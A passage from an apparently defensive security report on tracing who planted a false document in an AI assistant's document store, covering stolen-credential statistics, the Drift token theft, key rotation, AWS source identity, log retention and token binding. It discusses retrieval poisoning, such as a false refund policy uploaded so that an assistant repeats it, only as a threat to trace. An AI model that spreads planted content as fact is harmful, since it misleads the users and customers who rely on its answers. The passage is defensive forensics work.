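The Verizon percentages are from Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Security Point Break notes that Verizon's credential figure fell partly because Verizon now counts some cases of deception separately.

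The figures also count only how an intruder first got in, so one who exploits a software flaw and then steals a password is counted under software flaws. Mandiant has a separate category for break-ins that begin at another company, which made up 5% of its 2025 cases and included several at online software providers. A theft like Drift's could fall into that category even though the thieves used stolen tokens against every customer. In another 11% of cases, intruders began by deceiving someone over the phone, often to get a login.

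So the true share of intrusions that involve a stolen credential at some point is probably well above 9% or 13%. Neither report gives a rate for poisoned documents, and using these percentages as one would be a mistake.

### What rotation does to a trace

After the theft, Cloudflare issued new keys for all the services connected to its Salesforce account and began replacing them weekly. A thief who steals one of these keys and can't get the next one can use it for at most seven days.

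Frequent rotation can also help the investigator. If a key is valid for a year, a thief who used it in December could have copied it at any time since January. If it is valid for a day, the thief must have copied it that day, and the investigator can concentrate on the computers that held it.

But the log has to identify the key as well as the account, and the company needs an issuance record of who received each key and when. Without that record, an old key number is nearly meaningless. Rotation can therefore make attribution harder, because an investigator may still find a key that never changes on its owner's computer, but won't find one that was replaced after a day.

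Suppose the appliance company replaces its shared upload password with individual keys. Every morning, a server gives each of the 12 employees' computers a new key. The upload log contains key numbers and keeps its entries for 180 days, but the record of which computer received each key goes back only 90 days.

| Day | What happens | What an investigator could learn from the records |
|---|---|---|
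| 1 | The buyer's computer gets key 417, and somebody uses it to upload the false refund policy | Key 417, issued to the buyer |
| 2 | Key 417 expires | Key 417, issued to the buyer |
| 91 | The company deletes the issuance record for day 1 | Key 417, holder unknown |
| 120 | A customer's complaint leads to the file | Key 417, holder unknown |
| 181 | The company deletes the upload entry | No key number |

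On day 120, the company knows which key uploaded the file but is back to 12 suspects, as it was with the shared password. It could look for a backup of the issuance record or check what else key 417 did on day 1. If key 417 also updated a spreadsheet that only the buyer works on, the key was probably the buyer's. This still wouldn't show whether the buyer or a thief uploaded the policy.

The simplest solution is to copy the employee's name from the issuance record into the document's provenance record at upload. The name then lasts as long as the document, even if the logs are deleted. Otherwise, the company should keep each key's issuance entry for at least as long as any log entry or stored document that refers to the key.

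### Carrying a name through several roles

Large cloud services already issue temporary credentials. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a person or program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, and receive a key that typically expires after an hour. One role can then take on another. This keeps permissions narrow, but the person's name may not carry over from one role to the next.

Suppose the buyer logs in, takes on a role for editing documents, and uses it to take on a second role that can write to the assistant's store. AWS has an optional setting called source identity, which attaches a name when the buyer takes on the first role. The name stays attached in later roles, and the buyer can't change it.

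| Step | Who the log names without source identity | Who the log names with it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes on the editing role | The buyer | The buyer |
| Editing role takes on the writing role | The editing role | The editing role, for the buyer |
| Writing role uploads the file | The writing role | The writing role, for the buyer |

Without the setting, an investigator may still be able to work backwards, because AWS records each change of role and the identifier of the new temporary key. These entries act as the issuance record, and if one is missing, the trace stops at a role that dozens of people may use. AWS doesn't turn the setting on by default, so an administrator has to require it for every role in the chain, and the name it records is only as reliable as the first login.

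### How long logs last, and how long discovery takes

AWS's standard event history covers 90 days. It includes changes of role but not uploads of individual files to AWS's main storage service, which a company has to log separately. Microsoft 365 keeps standard audit records for 180 days, and keeps many of them for a year with more expensive licences. If a company uses the standard log and discovers a false Copilot answer seven months after it was given, the record of which files Copilot used will normally be gone.

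Mandiant's figures give a rough idea of how often such limits matter. In its 2025 investigations, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days. It was nine days when the breached company discovered the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider, such as the police, reported it. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days, so discovery on day 120 would be ordinary.

The distribution of discovery times shows how many intrusions would outlast a log:

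| How long the log lasts | Intrusions discovered after the first day's entries are gone |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 38% |
| 90 days | Between 12% and 38% |
| Six months | 12% |
| One year | 6% |

The range for 90 days is wide because Mandiant puts all intrusions discovered after one to six months in a single group. These figures may also be too optimistic for poisoned documents, because a planted file can go unretrieved for months, while an intruder moving around a network can set off alarms every day.

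The tokens were revoked 151 days after the first known suspicious activity at Salesloft. A 90-day log would have reached back only to 22 May that day, missing the first two months of activity. Mandiant could date the activity to March, so some older records must have survived.

*M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Google Cloud vice president (Kutscher, 2026), recommends keeping logs well beyond the standard 90 days. One type of malware had gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant's full report is less strict, recommending at least a year for administrative actions, 90 days for security events and 30 days for background information. A company that classed document uploads as security events and kept those logs for only the minimum 90 days would lose them before day 120.

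### Short-lived keys, bound tokens and longer logs

Mandiant recommends giving each integration its own short-lived credential with only the permissions it needs. For people, the equivalent is an individual key that expires within hours. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, because employees have to log in more often and overnight jobs fail when a key doesn't renew. Individual keys also let a manager see what each employee did and when, which a shared password partly hides.

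Binding a token to one device or program deals with theft more directly. In a method called DPoP, the program uses a secret key to sign a short message with each request. The server accepts the token only with a signature from the right key, so a copied token is useless on its own. However, the thieves in this case had got into Drift's own servers, so they could also have copied any signing keys stored there as ordinary files. Keys in a special chip are much harder to copy, although an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use them.

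A simpler restriction protected Okta, a company that sells login systems and also used Drift. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the thieves tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account but failed because the request came from an unauthorised network address. Okta's logs also recorded the attempts. In *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Okta reports that its controls worked again that October, when thieves stole tokens from another software provider, Gainsight. Okta sells products that provide some of these controls, but its account of the blocked token is specific, and the address matched those Google had published.

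Few companies restrict addresses in this way because it takes a lot of manual work and needs help from every supplier, as CyberScoop reported. Employees usually have to connect through the company's own network, which is a nuisance when they travel. Binding tokens to devices is also inconvenient, since an employee whose laptop breaks may be unable to work until the company approves another, and one who uses a personal phone has to let the company register it.

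Longer logs take little storage. Twelve employees with daily keys would produce 4,380 issuance entries a year, or less than a megabyte at 200 bytes each. Privacy is the stronger objection, since a year of full logs can show when people start work, where they log in from and what they read. EU data-protection law also requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its purpose.

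A company can reduce this problem by keeping some records longer than others. To trace a poisoned document, it mainly needs records of who uploaded what, and most employees read far more documents than they upload. It could therefore keep upload and issuance records for as long as the document is in the store, and delete records of ordinary reading after a few months. The upload log could contain key numbers instead of names, with the list of names stored separately and opened only when two people agree that there is something to investigate. Unlike Bain's activity log, the upload log should never contain working keys.
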